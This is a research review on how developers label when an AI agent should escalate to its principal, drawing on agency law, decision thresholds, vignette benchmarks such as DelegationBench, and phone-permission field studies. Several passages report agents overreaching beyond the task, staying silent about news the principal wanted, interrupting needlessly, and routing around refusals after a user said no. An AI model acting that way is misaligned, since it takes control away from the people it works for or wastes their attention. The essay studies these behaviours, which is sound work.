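# Hypothetical scenarios and records of real tasks as evidence of what people want an AI agent to raise

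## What an escalation label records

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for someone by using tools such as a file system, an email account or a web browser. Suppose a person tells one to clean up the Downloads folder on a laptop. Most of the files are plainly rubbish, such as old installers and duplicate images, but one is a large video that nobody has opened for four months. The agent could permanently delete the video, which the instruction arguably covers, or it could stop and ask.

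The person who gave the instruction is the principal. The term comes from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which an agent acts on a principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A principal can also be an organisation. An escalation occurs if the agent raises the matter of the video with its principal. An escalation label records whether the principal wanted, or would have wanted, the matter raised. Developers need such labels to test or train an agent's judgment, and the labels they treat as correct are their ground truth.

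### Permission, missing facts and news

The agent might raise the video because it needs permission. It has identified the file and what deletion would do, and is missing only the principal's approval. Or it might lack a fact, for example if the principal said to keep the final cut and the folder holds two files with that name. Or it might have news that the principal would want whatever happens to the video, such as that the backup they rely on stopped running in March.

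*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios for AI models, distinguishes missing permission from missing facts because each calls for a different fix. An agent that asks which of two identically named reports to move needs information. If it asks whether it may permanently delete a file that it could have moved to the Trash, it needs permission, even if it knows every relevant fact.

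News goes in the opposite direction, from agent to principal. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, call it information disclosure and sort it into corrections of a false belief, available options, constraints, consequences, and information that the agent looked up unprompted. In one of their retail cases, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a garden hose that was part of a larger order. One agent explained that the shop could cancel only the whole order, and the customer decided to keep it. Another agent asked the customer to confirm the reason for cancelling and got a yes, but never mentioned the constraint, which was the information that mattered.

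Human agents already owe their principals news of this kind. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's duty to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that the agent knows the principal would wish to have. It also points out that this duty is hard to apply to AI because there is no settled way to establish what an AI agent "knows". A more mundane problem for labelling is that a single yes-or-no label for "should have raised it" merges all three reasons. A principal who doesn't want to approve deletions may still very much want to hear about the backup.

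### When asking pays

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term escalation policy for the criteria by which an agent stops for human input, and describes the policy as a balance between the cost of interruption and the risk of acting alone. For permission, the simplest version of that balance fits on one line. Let p be the chance that the principal would object, L the loss from proceeding wrongly, and c the cost of the interruption. Proceeding in silence costs p × L on average, and asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask when

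p × L > c.

If remaking the video would cost $200 and a question uses $4 worth of the principal's time, asking is worthwhile when p, the chance that the principal would object, is above 4/200, or 2%. At 1%, the expected loss from not asking is $2, so the agent should proceed. At 5%, it is $10, so the agent should ask. The principal will still answer "go ahead" to nineteen out of twenty questions at that 5% level, though all twenty were worth asking, so an approval does not show that the principal would have preferred not to be asked.

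This reasoning goes back at least to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, and compared the expected utility of doing nothing, opening a dialogue and acting. The comparison typically yields two thresholds. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at intermediate ones and acted at high ones. The folder rule has only one threshold because it assumes that an agent that doesn't ask will delete. Suppose the agent may also leave the video alone, and that this costs the principal $10 in clutter if they wanted it gone. Asking must then also beat leaving it, which requires (1 − p) × $10 > $4, or p below 60%. The agent should therefore ask when p is between 2% and 60%, and leave the video alone without asking when p is above 60%.

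Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general rule. The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the value of the best action available now. The agent asks only if that difference exceeds c. Their framework combines the ambiguity of the request, the stakes and the user's effort, and they criticise agents that ask whenever confidence drops below a fixed level, because such agents ignore the stakes. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows formally that a fixed probability threshold is guaranteed to be optimal only under restrictive conditions, such as when the value of acting rises steadily with the probability while the action's other attributes stay fixed. The 2% threshold is therefore specific to this video, and for a file worth $20 it would be 20%.

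All of this assumes that the principal replies promptly and correctly, and that the reply tells the agent what to do. Pochampally tested part of that assumption by answering 227 questions from AI models with the same approval. The model went ahead 97.5% of the time after a simple permission question, 75.0% after a question that mixed permission with a request for information, 65.0% after a choice between alternatives and 33.3% after a question about timing. The assumption is therefore nearly true for simple permission questions but poor for many of the other questions agents ask.

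The calculation can account for imperfect answers. If only half of the agent's questions about files get a usable reply, and it deletes anyway after the other half, asking prevents half as much loss and the threshold doubles to 4%. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) gives a fuller example, which includes answers that leave the robot relying on its own diagnosis and answers that lead to the wrong repair. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected loss is 7.0 from acting and 5.4 from asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) notes that Horvitz's model omits the possibility that no answer comes in time. When waiting itself causes losses, the agent can no longer decide just by checking a threshold.

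### The price of an interruption

The $4 figure was chosen for convenience. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the attention that questions demand. It counts one unit per question, plus up to one unit if the question is hard to read and up to one if it is avoidable. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions, their judgments of which took more effort matched this measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. Across eight models and four customer-service settings with simulated users, a cap of one to three questions reduced the attention demanded by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward, which means that much of the questioning without a cap added little.

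Questions also affect one another. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and starts to approve without looking, and finds that safety peaks at an escalation rate below 100%. The downside of asking about the video therefore includes a somewhat worse answer about the next file.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents the most developed recent theory of asking when human attention is limited. In its model, several agents share one human, who is available only now and then and answers one question at a time. Each agent has its own task and its own missing fact. It can search old records for the fact, ask the human, or do work that doesn't depend on it. The model includes separate penalties for notifying the human, using the human's time for an answer, and delaying the task.

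They find, counterintuitively, that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask *sooner*, because the answer may arrive while it works, whereas searching would displace that work. In their example, the human is available half the time and the records have a 50% chance of containing the fact. Adding one unit of other work makes it better to ask first than to search first, and raises the probability that the human ends up answering from 50% to 75%. They therefore warn against judging agents solely by how rarely they ask.

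Wang and colleagues also prove that no priority score computed from one task alone can always pick the right question for the human to answer next. Suppose an urgent task is missing a fact that is probably in the records, and a less urgent task is missing one that probably isn't. If only those two are waiting, the human should answer the urgent one. If there is also a third task that only the human can resolve, the less urgent one should go first while the urgent task's agent searches. The theorems assume that every answer is correct and deal with missing facts, so they don't carry over directly to permission or news. But the dependence on the queue is still a problem for anyone collecting labels, because whether the principal wanted to hear about the video at three o'clock depends partly on what else was waiting then, which a description of the video doesn't include.

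### Wanted when, and by whom

If the agent asks about the video, the principal can say whether the question was welcome. If it deletes the file without asking, there is no reaction to record. The principal may never notice, or may mind but not complain. For everything an agent did not raise, the label is a claim about what someone *would have* wanted, and that claim changes depending on when the person makes it.

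Suppose that on Monday the principal tells the agent in advance not to ask about anything in Downloads. They are picturing installers and would care about any given file with a probability of perhaps 0.5%, so the expected loss is at most $1 and a question that costs $4 isn't worth asking. On Thursday the agent reaches the video, and the principal sees from its name that it might belong to a client's project. The chance that they would object to deleting it is now more like 10%, which makes the expected loss $20, and they want to be asked. On Friday they review the deletions, still not knowing whether anyone will need the video, and remember that the raw footage is on another drive. Remaking the file would cost $20, so the expected loss was only $2 and the agent didn't need to ask. The following week the client asks for the video, the other drive turns out to be corrupt, and the principal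 concludes that the agent obviously should have asked.

The principal was sincere every time. What changed was their estimate of p or L, and in the last judgment p stopped being an estimate: knowledge of the outcome turns it into 0 or 1, which is why such knowledge can bias a verdict on the agent's decision. (Thursday's answer has its own complication, since the question may have created the preference that it recorded.)

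DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, writes that in agency law an agent must interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time it decides how to act. The American Law Institute ties actual authority to the agent's reasonable belief when it acts, and ends that authority once circumstances show that the principal would no longer assent. Both favour the person's wishes on Thursday over their rule from Monday, at least where the agent can tell that the two differ. But Monday's rule still has some force. DeMott also describes a kind of consent that expresses the principal's will in advance and can bind them to a deal with a third party that they no longer want. And a person who says "don't ask" may be choosing an uninterrupted week, knowing that they will lose an occasional file.

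An agent's decision seems most fairly scored against a judgment that uses only what the agent could have known when it decided. Zhang and colleagues rated the value of questions this way, using an AI judge that was given the question and the conversation before it, but not the reply or the result. A judgment made with knowledge of the outcome is better suited to estimating L.

The legal question is what the agent's own principal wants, but the labels in many tests record what strangers want, and strangers disagree. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios for Pochampally, choosing from four possible responses, and were unanimous on 79. Pochampally therefore does not treat their majority label as ground truth or as a measure of what users in general prefer.

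Some of that disagreement may be error, but people can also disagree because they value interruptions differently. Suppose a file has a 3% chance of objection and a $200 loss if the principal objects, for an expected loss of $6. A principal who prices an interruption at $4 is right to want the question, and one who prices it at $10 is right not to. If seven in ten principals resemble the first, the label for a typical principal is "ask", and an agent that follows it perfectly will annoy the other three every time. Collecting more labels from other people would make the seven-in-ten estimate more precise but wouldn't stop the agent from annoying those three. Horvitz gave LookOut default utilities and let each user replace them, which still looks sensible. The agent can start from the typical principal's preferences, but evidence from the actual principal should override them.

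### Two errors and three sources

Under-escalation is failing to raise what the principal wanted raised, and over-escalation is raising what they did not. In the folder example, one wrongful deletion does as much harm as fifty needless questions, so a single accuracy figure that counts both errors equally can hide most of the harm. Overreach, which is acting beyond what the assigned task authorised, overlaps with under-escalation but is not the same. An agent that keeps quiet about the broken backup under-escalates but does not overreach. The choice of label also determines which error is counted. Thursday's question was welcome, but it counts as an over-escalation if it is scored against Monday's rule.

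How far to trust any of these counts depends on ecological validity, which is how closely a study's conditions match those in which people will use its results. Someone reading about a stranger's folder doesn't risk losing a video or having their afternoon interrupted. All ten AI models that Pochampally tested stopped to ask less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they judged a described action. For one of them, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Several conditions changed at once between the two settings, so the cause is unclear. The drop in models doesn't prove that the people who supply labels would shift in a similar way, but it is a reason to check whether they do.

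Labels can come from vignettes, in-the-moment prompts or logs. With a vignette, a person reads a short invented or adapted scenario and says what they would want. With an in-the-moment prompt, the principal answers the same question during a real delegated task. Logs record an agent's actions and the principal's approvals, refusals and interruptions, and the principal, another person or a model can label them later.

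## Vignette studies

A single vignette about the Downloads video produces one label for one file. The label doesn't include the reason for the answer, so it is little help with the next file, which may be less valuable, recoverable, or in a folder that colleagues can see.

Watching people use a real agent doesn't necessarily explain their responses either. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally and two colleagues gave students a general-purpose agent and a series of tasks. The students responded to the highest-stakes task much as they did to the low-stakes ones, but a different task made them lose trust and want to confirm the agent's actions. The researchers suspected this was because the action was irreversible and visible to other people. But that task also differed from the rest in the type of action and its social consequences, so they couldn't tell which difference mattered.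 They recommend a factorial design, which varies each feature independently.

### Building a factorial study

Much of the practical knowledge about these designs comes from health care and the social sciences. In *Determinants of intentions to monitor antihypertensive medication adherence in Irish community pharmacy*, a survey of pharmacists, all the scenarios have the same skeleton, and the researchers fill its gaps at random from lists of plausible values. For the Downloads folder, the skeleton could be:

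*You asked your agent to [delete / list] old files in [a private folder / a folder you share with a client]. It is about to [move to the Trash / permanently delete] a video that would cost [$20 / $200] to remake.*

The gaps correspond to scope, visibility, reversibility and stakes. With two values for each, there are 16 possible vignettes. Each gap is filled at random, independently of the others, so permanent deletions are no more likely than moves to the Trash to involve a $200 video. The price therefore can't explain a difference between the answers about deletions and those about moves to the Trash.

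As the number of features grows, there are too many combinations for one person to rate, so each respondent rates only some of them. *Changing the frame*, a survey about separating dairy calves from cows, had five features with two values each. It used 16 of the 32 possible vignettes and showed each respondent eight. *Comforting styles of serious illness conversations*, a Swiss survey, drew 1,000 vignettes from 55,296 possible ones and gave each participant five. *The attractiveness of jobs in the German care sector* cites a recommended maximum of nine features and ten vignettes per person, because people otherwise tire or start to answer by rules of thumb. Some studies use more vignettes than that. In *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments* (Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz, 2020), 408 students rated 20 each. The paper found no difference between vignettes in running text and in tables, and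 it recommends showing vignettes in random order.

The researcher must also decide which answers to offer. "Go ahead" and "ask me first" are enough for the calculation below, but they may be too crude. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 uses of AI agents in nine areas of life. In open-ended responses, participants often wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. Such a person might prefer to approve a finished draft rather than answer a question before the agent starts.

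The last step is to estimate how much each feature matters. Let F be the feature of interest, such as permanent deletion, with F = 1 if it is present and F = 0 if it is not, and let Z stand for all the other features. The effect of F is

effect(F) = average over Z of [P(ask | F = 1, Z) − P(ask | F = 0, Z)].

If chance sets every feature independently, this equals a simple difference between two shares:

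effect(F) = share answering "ask" when F = 1 − share answering "ask" when F = 0.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) gives the derivation for a closely related design, in which respondents usually choose between two profiles, and calls the quantity the average marginal component effect. The derivation requires, among other things, that the vignettes a person has already seen don't affect their next answer.

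Suppose 200 people each rate eight of the 16 Downloads vignettes, giving 1,600 answers, and the shares answering "ask" are as follows.

| | $20 video | $200 video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to Trash | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| Delete permanently | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Difference | 10 points | 50 points | 30 points |

The average effect of permanent deletion is 65% − 35% = 30 percentage points, but it is 50 points for expensive videos and only 10 for cheap ones. This roughly fits the rule p × L > c, because permanence raises the loss L but changes the decision only if it pushes the expected loss above the burden of asking. The average also depends on the researcher's decision to make half of the videos expensive. If nine in ten of the files that an agent handles in practice are cheap, the average effect is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 points, so a study that reports only the average across its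 vignettes can overstate the effect on a real user's files by about a factor of two.

The 1,600 answers also come from only 200 people, and the analysis has to allow for the fact that one person's answers tend to be similar. The same average could result from everyone becoming somewhat more likely to want a question or from a minority changing their minds completely, and the difference matters for an agent that works for one person.

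### What people would let an assistant share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied that variation between people. They recruited 205 US adults, kept the answers of 203, and asked them to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as a Social Security number with a tax program. The options were to always share, share this time but ask next time, refuse this time but ask next time, or always refuse. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

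A language model generated the requests and the researchers filtered them, leaving 65 questions in eight domains rather than a full factorial design. Finance questions therefore differ from entertainment questions in data sensitivity, tool and purpose all at once. Wu and colleagues first asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them more privacy-conscious, and attached a warning about unnecessary data to every permission question. They hoped this would bring the answers closer to people's real attitudes, but it may also have made participants more careful than they would be when busy.

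When the data were necessary, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time on average and "never share" 10.7%. In more than half of cases, they chose one of the two middle options, which matter most for an agent that must decide when to ask, because participants wanted the assistant to come back to them. "Always share" ranged from 55.6% in entertainment to 22.2% in finance, and it also varied within domains. In travel, participants chose it 43.9% of the time for the calendar but 17.8% for cloud storage, where the assistant would fetch passport scans and visa records. A rule such as "don't ask about travel" would therefore miss a distinction that many people care about.

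The unnecessary data made participants more wary, but they did not reliably spot it. The share who answered "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. When participants mistakenly thought the data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. Such an answer is hard to use as a label because the person consented to a request they had misunderstood, and they might well have wanted the assistant to point out that the tool didn't need the data.

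People agreed more about some kinds of data than others. The standard deviation of their decisions was 0.125 for music listening history and 0.498 for account credentials, where 0.5 would mean an even split between sharing and refusing. Individuals were more consistent, especially in entertainment and smart-home questions, where about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. Only 32–44% did so in shopping, finance and travel. This suggests that a few answers from the person the agent acts for could be more useful than many from strangers, at least in the simpler domains.

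Wu and colleagues tested this by building a model to predict each person's answers. It combined a language model, given the person's background and earlier answers, with a recommender system based on people who had answered similarly. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall, and 94.4% on the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest. Accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier answers from the person and 77.7% with one to four.

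These numbers are less relevant to escalation than they look, because Wu and colleagues scored the model only on "always" and "never". They dropped every "ask me next time", the answer an agent most needs to predict when deciding whether to ask. Of the 7,563 remaining decisions, 5,244 were "always", so a rule that shared everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model without a history. With a history, the model was right 85.1% of the time, so a person's answers do help to predict their other answers. But it would still have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share. Restricting the model to its most confident predictions would leave about three requests in four for the person to decide.

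### DelegationBench's matched pairs

Pochampally varied features more systematically. Of the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, 96 form 48 matched pairs, 12 each for scope, stakes, reversibility and visibility. The scenarios in each pair are supposed to differ in only one feature. In one scope pair, the agent is about to move a meeting to 3 PM, and the user has either asked for that or said, "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." The remaining 60 scenarios are mostly checks, such as paraphrases, cases with a missing fact, and cases that combine alarming words with harmless consequences.

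The three students who labelled the scenarios could choose to act, ask for permission, request missing information or refuse. Pochampally measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On whether the agent should act at all, pairs of annotators disagreed on an average of 22.65% of scenarios. Matching their labels at random would give 49.58% disagreement, so α = 1 − 22.65/49.58 = .543. Across all four responses, α was .437. Researchers can therefore trust such labels more on whether the agent should have stopped than on why. On the 12 scenarios that Pochampally wrote to lack a necessary fact, the majority chose "request missing information" only eight times and told the agent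 to go ahead three times.

In the scope pairs, the annotators' votes to act fell only from 80.6% (29 of 36) to 52.8% (19 of 36) when the instruction no longer covered the action. A majority still voted to act in eight of the 12 pairs, including the one in which the user had only asked for a review of the calendar, while the models were far stricter.

| Feature changed | Change in annotators' majority for "act" | Change in models' rate of acting |
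|---|---|---|
| Action no longer requested | −8.3 points | −78.3 to −100 points |
| Higher stakes | −10.0 points | 0 to −65.0 points |
| Irreversible | −10.0 points | −16.7 to −63.3 points |
| Visible to others | 0 points | +1.7 to −16.7 points |

People may delegate more broadly than their words suggest, and may be glad to find the meeting moved. Pochampally also considers that three people may be too small a sample and that majority labels may hide real disagreement. The votes to act fell by 58.3 points for one annotator and by only 8.3 for another. An agent that learned from the majority would sometimes overreach and be scored as correct.

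The annotators' column is weak evidence because there were only 10 to 12 usable pairs per feature, so each non-zero figure amounts to a net change in one pair. A majority of annotators also already opposed acting in 90% of the low-stakes scenarios, so raising the stakes could hardly make the majority more cautious. The majority favoured acting in every visibility scenario, so the lack of a visibility effect doesn't show that people are indifferent to who sees the result.

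It is also hard to change only one feature of a written scenario. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also differed in another way, such as whether the task could succeed or whether the user would lose money for an unrelated reason. Excluding those pairs cut the measured effect of stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol from 41.7 to 12.0 points, but raised it for Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.0 to 100. The Downloads example has the same problem. Replacing "an old video" with "your wedding video" makes losing the file worse, but it also makes it more likely that the user wants to keep it, so a difference in answers could come from either change.

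The majority labels are best treated as only what Pochampally calls an informed reference point, because the three annotators all had technical training, agreed only moderately, and reached no majority on seven scenarios. A model's score also depends heavily on which annotator it is compared with. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one of them on 52.7% of scenarios and with another on 77.9%. The ranking of the models was much more stable, with correlations between annotators from .830 to .976. The labels may therefore be good enough to compare models on these scenarios, but they can't establish that any model asks when its user would want it to.

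The question put to annotators is another reason for caution. They worked from a definition in which "ask" meant that the action *required* the user's explicit permission, so they were judging what an instruction authorises, not what they would want the agent to raise. A person might think that an agent is entitled to move a meeting and still want it to ask, or think that it needs permission and still find being asked a nuisance.

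### Scoring models on vignettes

Even with perfect labels, agreement on vignettes would be an incomplete test of a model. To show this, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checks for risky words and phrases suggesting missing information. It agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only nine of the 48 matched pairs (19%), compared with 46–71% for the models. Pochampally deliberately gave the rule an unfair advantage by writing it after seeing the scenarios, but its score still shows that high agreement is possible with little sensitivity to the features that should matter.

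The wording of the question can also change the result. Pochampally gave each model the same 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, including a shorter version, one phrased like a policy, and one with no fixed options. The rate of acting changed by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, but never by more than 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8. A finding that a model "acts in 65% of cases" may therefore partly reflect how the question was asked, and Pochampally recommends reporting the spread across formats and varying the order of the options. The human annotators all used the same interface, so there is no comparable figure for them. It is mildly reassuring that Sauer and colleagues' students were unaffected by whether they saw text or tables, but that is a smaller change than rephrasing the options.

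A more serious problem is that all ten models chose to ask less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell the most, from 47.5% to 4.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell the least, from 19.2% to 15.8%. Each model still took the action more often in the scenarios where it more often judged that it should. But models that were more cautious than others when judging were not reliably more cautious when acting. Vignettes may therefore help identify the situations in which a particular model hesitates, but they are a poor guide to how often it will interrupt its user.

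When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules about when to ask, their accuracy was 97.3–100%, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. This makes it less likely that the models can't follow instructions about asking. The difficulty is in ambiguous cases, where somebody has to work out what the principal would want.

### Strengths and weaknesses of invented cases

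The main advantage of vignettes is control. Researchers can create 16 nearly identical files that differ only in price, visibility and the other chosen features, a set that no real week of work would contain. Vignettes can also cover events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a survey of 115. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive. Researchers can present that case to a thousand people without putting any computer at risk. Because the files and meetings are imaginary, nobody has to reveal private data. Pochampally could release all the scenarios with their labels, whereas Salerno and colleagues had to withhold their interview transcripts to protect confidentiality.

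Whoever writes the vignettes decides how common each situation is. A majority of annotators opposed acting in 80 of the 149 *DelegationBench* scenarios that had a majority decision. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with them most, acted in 20.2% of those 80 cases and held back in 29.0% of the others. With that mix, about three in four of its interruptions would be welcome. Suppose the same error rates applied to 1,000 real actions, and the principal wanted the model to raise 20 of them. The model would correctly hold back on about 16 of those and needlessly on 284 of the other 980, so only about one interruption in 19 would be welcome. Vignettes can be used to estimate the error rates, but records of real use are needed to find out how often each situation occurs.

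Listing features also draws attention to them. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model a decision as a weighted sum of considerations, with weights that add up to one. If someone deciding about a real file weighs ten considerations equally, each has a weight of one tenth. A vignette that mentions only four of them raises each weight to one quarter, so a change in any of the four has two and a half times the effect. Fu and Li show that, under some conditions, attention and salience can also reverse the direction of an effect or change which of two features matters more. Their tests on existing and new experiments support the prediction that effects shrink or even reverse as more features are listed.

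With AI agents, the distortion could be worse, because people often read real permission requests quickly. Among the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 33.6% said they skim requests, a quarter said they focus on the command or title, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Someone who reads a vignette about permanent deletion from a shared folder has to notice that the deletion is permanent and the folder is shared, while the same person at work might see only the word "delete". A researcher who wants to predict what people will click should probably copy the real prompt closely. A fuller description is better for learning what people would want if they understood the situation.

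People lose nothing by answering a vignette carelessly. *Development of GROVE*, a reporting guideline for vignette experiments in health care, defines their outcomes as proxies for real ones. Treischl and Wolbring's *The Past, Present and Future of Factorial Survey Experiments* reviews studies published between 1982 and 2018. Its abstract, as reproduced by the sociology site Soziopolis, lists the prediction of behaviour among the unresolved problems. The only direct remedy is to compare people's answers with their later choices.

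The respondent may also be someone other than the agent's principal. Wu and colleagues' participants answered about their own data and would be the principals if the imaginary assistant existed. But Pochampally's students judged instructions from users they had never met, and had to guess those users' calendars and tolerance for interruptions.

### What fixed vignettes leave out

The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study based their decisions on many things that a short scenario rarely includes. Of the 107, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission if the agent was working in an isolated environment, and 57.0% if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Almost a third said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Reversibility also depended partly on the user, since one interviewee relied on backups and version control to undo mistakes. The same deletion may therefore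 be much more serious for one principal than for another, a difference that is lost when a vignette simply calls it "irreversible".

Other influences build up over time. A third of respondents said they had become less careful with requests, and interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts or facing too many to review. One described reading nothing while working to a three-hour deadline. A researcher can add time pressure to a vignette, and the Irish pharmacy survey recommends factorial designs partly because they can include it. But reading about a deadline is a weak substitute for having one, and a single paragraph probably can't reproduce the effect of reviewing a request after dozens of others that day.

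Vignettes also tend to end when the participant answers, though in a real task the agent would keep working. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems should distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A "no" in a vignette study is ambiguous in the same way, unless the researcher asks what the agent should do next.

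Salerno and colleagues relied on practitioners' self-reports and did not observe them at work. The 61.7% who said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data were also predicting what they would do in a situation that the survey barely described. The study is better evidence of which circumstances matter to people than of how much each one changes their decisions.

Researchers can bring some of these circumstances into vignettes by starting from real cases, as *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of health-care research, recommends. They can also ask participants whether they have been in the situation themselves. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how agents fail their users, participants read a short scenario and then said whether something like it had ever happened to them. Those who said yes described the most recent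 occasion, including what they had been trying to do and what went wrong. A study of escalation could use this method to check whether people who have lost a file to an agent want agents to ask more questions than people who have only imagined losing one do.

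## Prompts answered during real tasks

When a principal answers a question about the Downloads video during the real task, they know which client the video might belong to, what else is waiting and how much they mind the interruption. A vignette has to describe all of that or leave it out.

### Experience sampling

Researchers call this method experience sampling. Software detects a chosen kind of event, such as an agent deleting a file. It selects some of these events at random, with a known probability, and shows the person a short question about each one selected. It stores the answer with its context, such as the file, the agent's instructions, the time of day and the program the person was using.

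Suppose an agent moves 200 files to the Trash in a week and permanently deletes 10. A researcher who asks about one move in 20 and every deletion will ask roughly 20 questions, half of them about deletions, though deletions are only 5% of the actions. The researcher can correct for this by weighting the answers, because they know the probability of asking about each kind of action. They wouldn't know the probabilities if the principal had chosen which questions to answer.

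To find under-escalation, the software must ask the principal about actions the agent took silently as well as its permission requests, which occur only where the agent or its settings already called for a question. If the software asks just before the deletion, that question is itself an escalation, so the principal never experiences the agent's silence and can't compare the two. Asking an hour later doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, but by then the principal may know how things turned out.

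The researcher must also decide how often to ask. *Using Wearable Sensors and Real Time Inference to Understand Human Recall* (2008), a study of how well people report when they sit and walk, suggests that five to eight questions a day may best balance recall against annoyance. It also found that asking at fixed times improved accuracy and annoyed people less, but an agent's actions, such as deleting files, don't happen at fixed times. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2008) warn that experience sampling often demands so much that participants drop out or stop answering. They improved compliance by showing people charts of their own data. In a study of escalation, such charts could change the behavior being studied, since someone who sees how rarely they refuse their agent may start refusing more.

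### Smartphone permissions

The fullest precedent is a series of studies of smartphone apps, which request access to a phone's location or contacts much as an agent requests access to files. Before version 6.0, Android made users accept all of an app's permissions when they installed it. Version 6.0 instead asked users the first time an app requested a type of data, and applied the answer to every later request. Apps requested data too often for Android to ask every time. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues, in *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, report more than 200 requests an hour in their first field study, which had 36 participants.

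Their next study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), tested whether a person's first answer predicted what they wanted later. The researchers modified the phones that 131 people used for an average of 32 days. The phones recorded 176 million events, including 96 million requests for sensitive data. Once a day, each phone showed a prompt asking whether its owner, given the choice, would have allowed a request that had just occurred. The prompts favoured frequent combinations of app, data type and visibility (whether the owner could tell that the app was running), and covered each combination at most three times. Participants answered 4,224 prompts and wanted to deny 60% of the requests.

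These answers had no effect on the apps, so the researchers could use them to simulate several policies. To simulate a policy of asking on first use, they checked each person's first answer about an app and a type of data against that person's later answers about the same pair. They compared this policy with a contextual model based on the type of data, the app's visibility, the time of day and how often the person had denied similar requests.

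| Policy | Prompts per person | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 0 | 25.0% |
| Contextual model, using only other people's answers | 0 | 66.6% |
| Ask on first use | 12 | 84.6% |
| Contextual model, adding the person's own answers | 12 | 96.8% |

With the same number of prompts, the contextual model cut the error rate from 15.4% to 3.2%. It also did far better with a person's own answers than without them. Wu and colleagues later found the same pattern with their imaginary assistant.

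The medians cover two very different groups. In one, 53% of the participants allowed nearly everything or denied nearly everything, and their first answers were right 93% of the time. The other 47% varied their decisions with the app's visibility, and their first answers were right 64% of the time. The contextual model reduced this second group's errors by 43% but was still wrong about one time in five, so an agent working for someone in this group would have to keep asking.

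The sampling method also limits what we can learn from the study about rare events. It favoured frequent requests, so 55% of the prompts concerned Wi-Fi data that can reveal a phone's location. This suited researchers who wanted to reduce the most common prompts, but a study of agents needs to capture rare actions, because an important deletion may happen only once a month.

### When a refusal has consequences

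Participants in the 2017 study could refuse a map app their location and still get directions. Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues (2018), in *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)*, enforced the answers, so a refusal could affect how an app worked. For a week, 37 people used phones that prompted them up to four times a day. If they denied an app access to the microphone, the phone gave it a recording of whale song instead.

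They denied 24% of requests, compared with 60% in the earlier study. The two studies had different participants and covered different types of data, so the consequences of denying a request may not explain the whole drop. But a large drop would be expected if people value their privacy and also want their apps to work, because denying a hypothetical request doesn't affect the app, even when the question appears at the right moment.

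Context still helped to predict people's choices once refusals had consequences, even though the 2017 study did not predict well how often people would refuse. People's first answers matched their later ones 80% of the time. The contextual model matched them 95% of the time when the researchers ran it afterwards on the collected answers, and 90% of the time when it ran live on the phones. The researchers attribute the gap between the two model results to how they had set up the model's training.

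Some participants also misunderstood what they were answering. Almost a third didn't know that Android applies a first-use answer to every later request, and most of them thought it lasted for one request, one session or some other limited time. The researchers discarded the answers of four other people who misread the study's prompts. If a user says yes to one deletion and the agent records permission for all deletions, the label is wrong even though the user answered sincerely.

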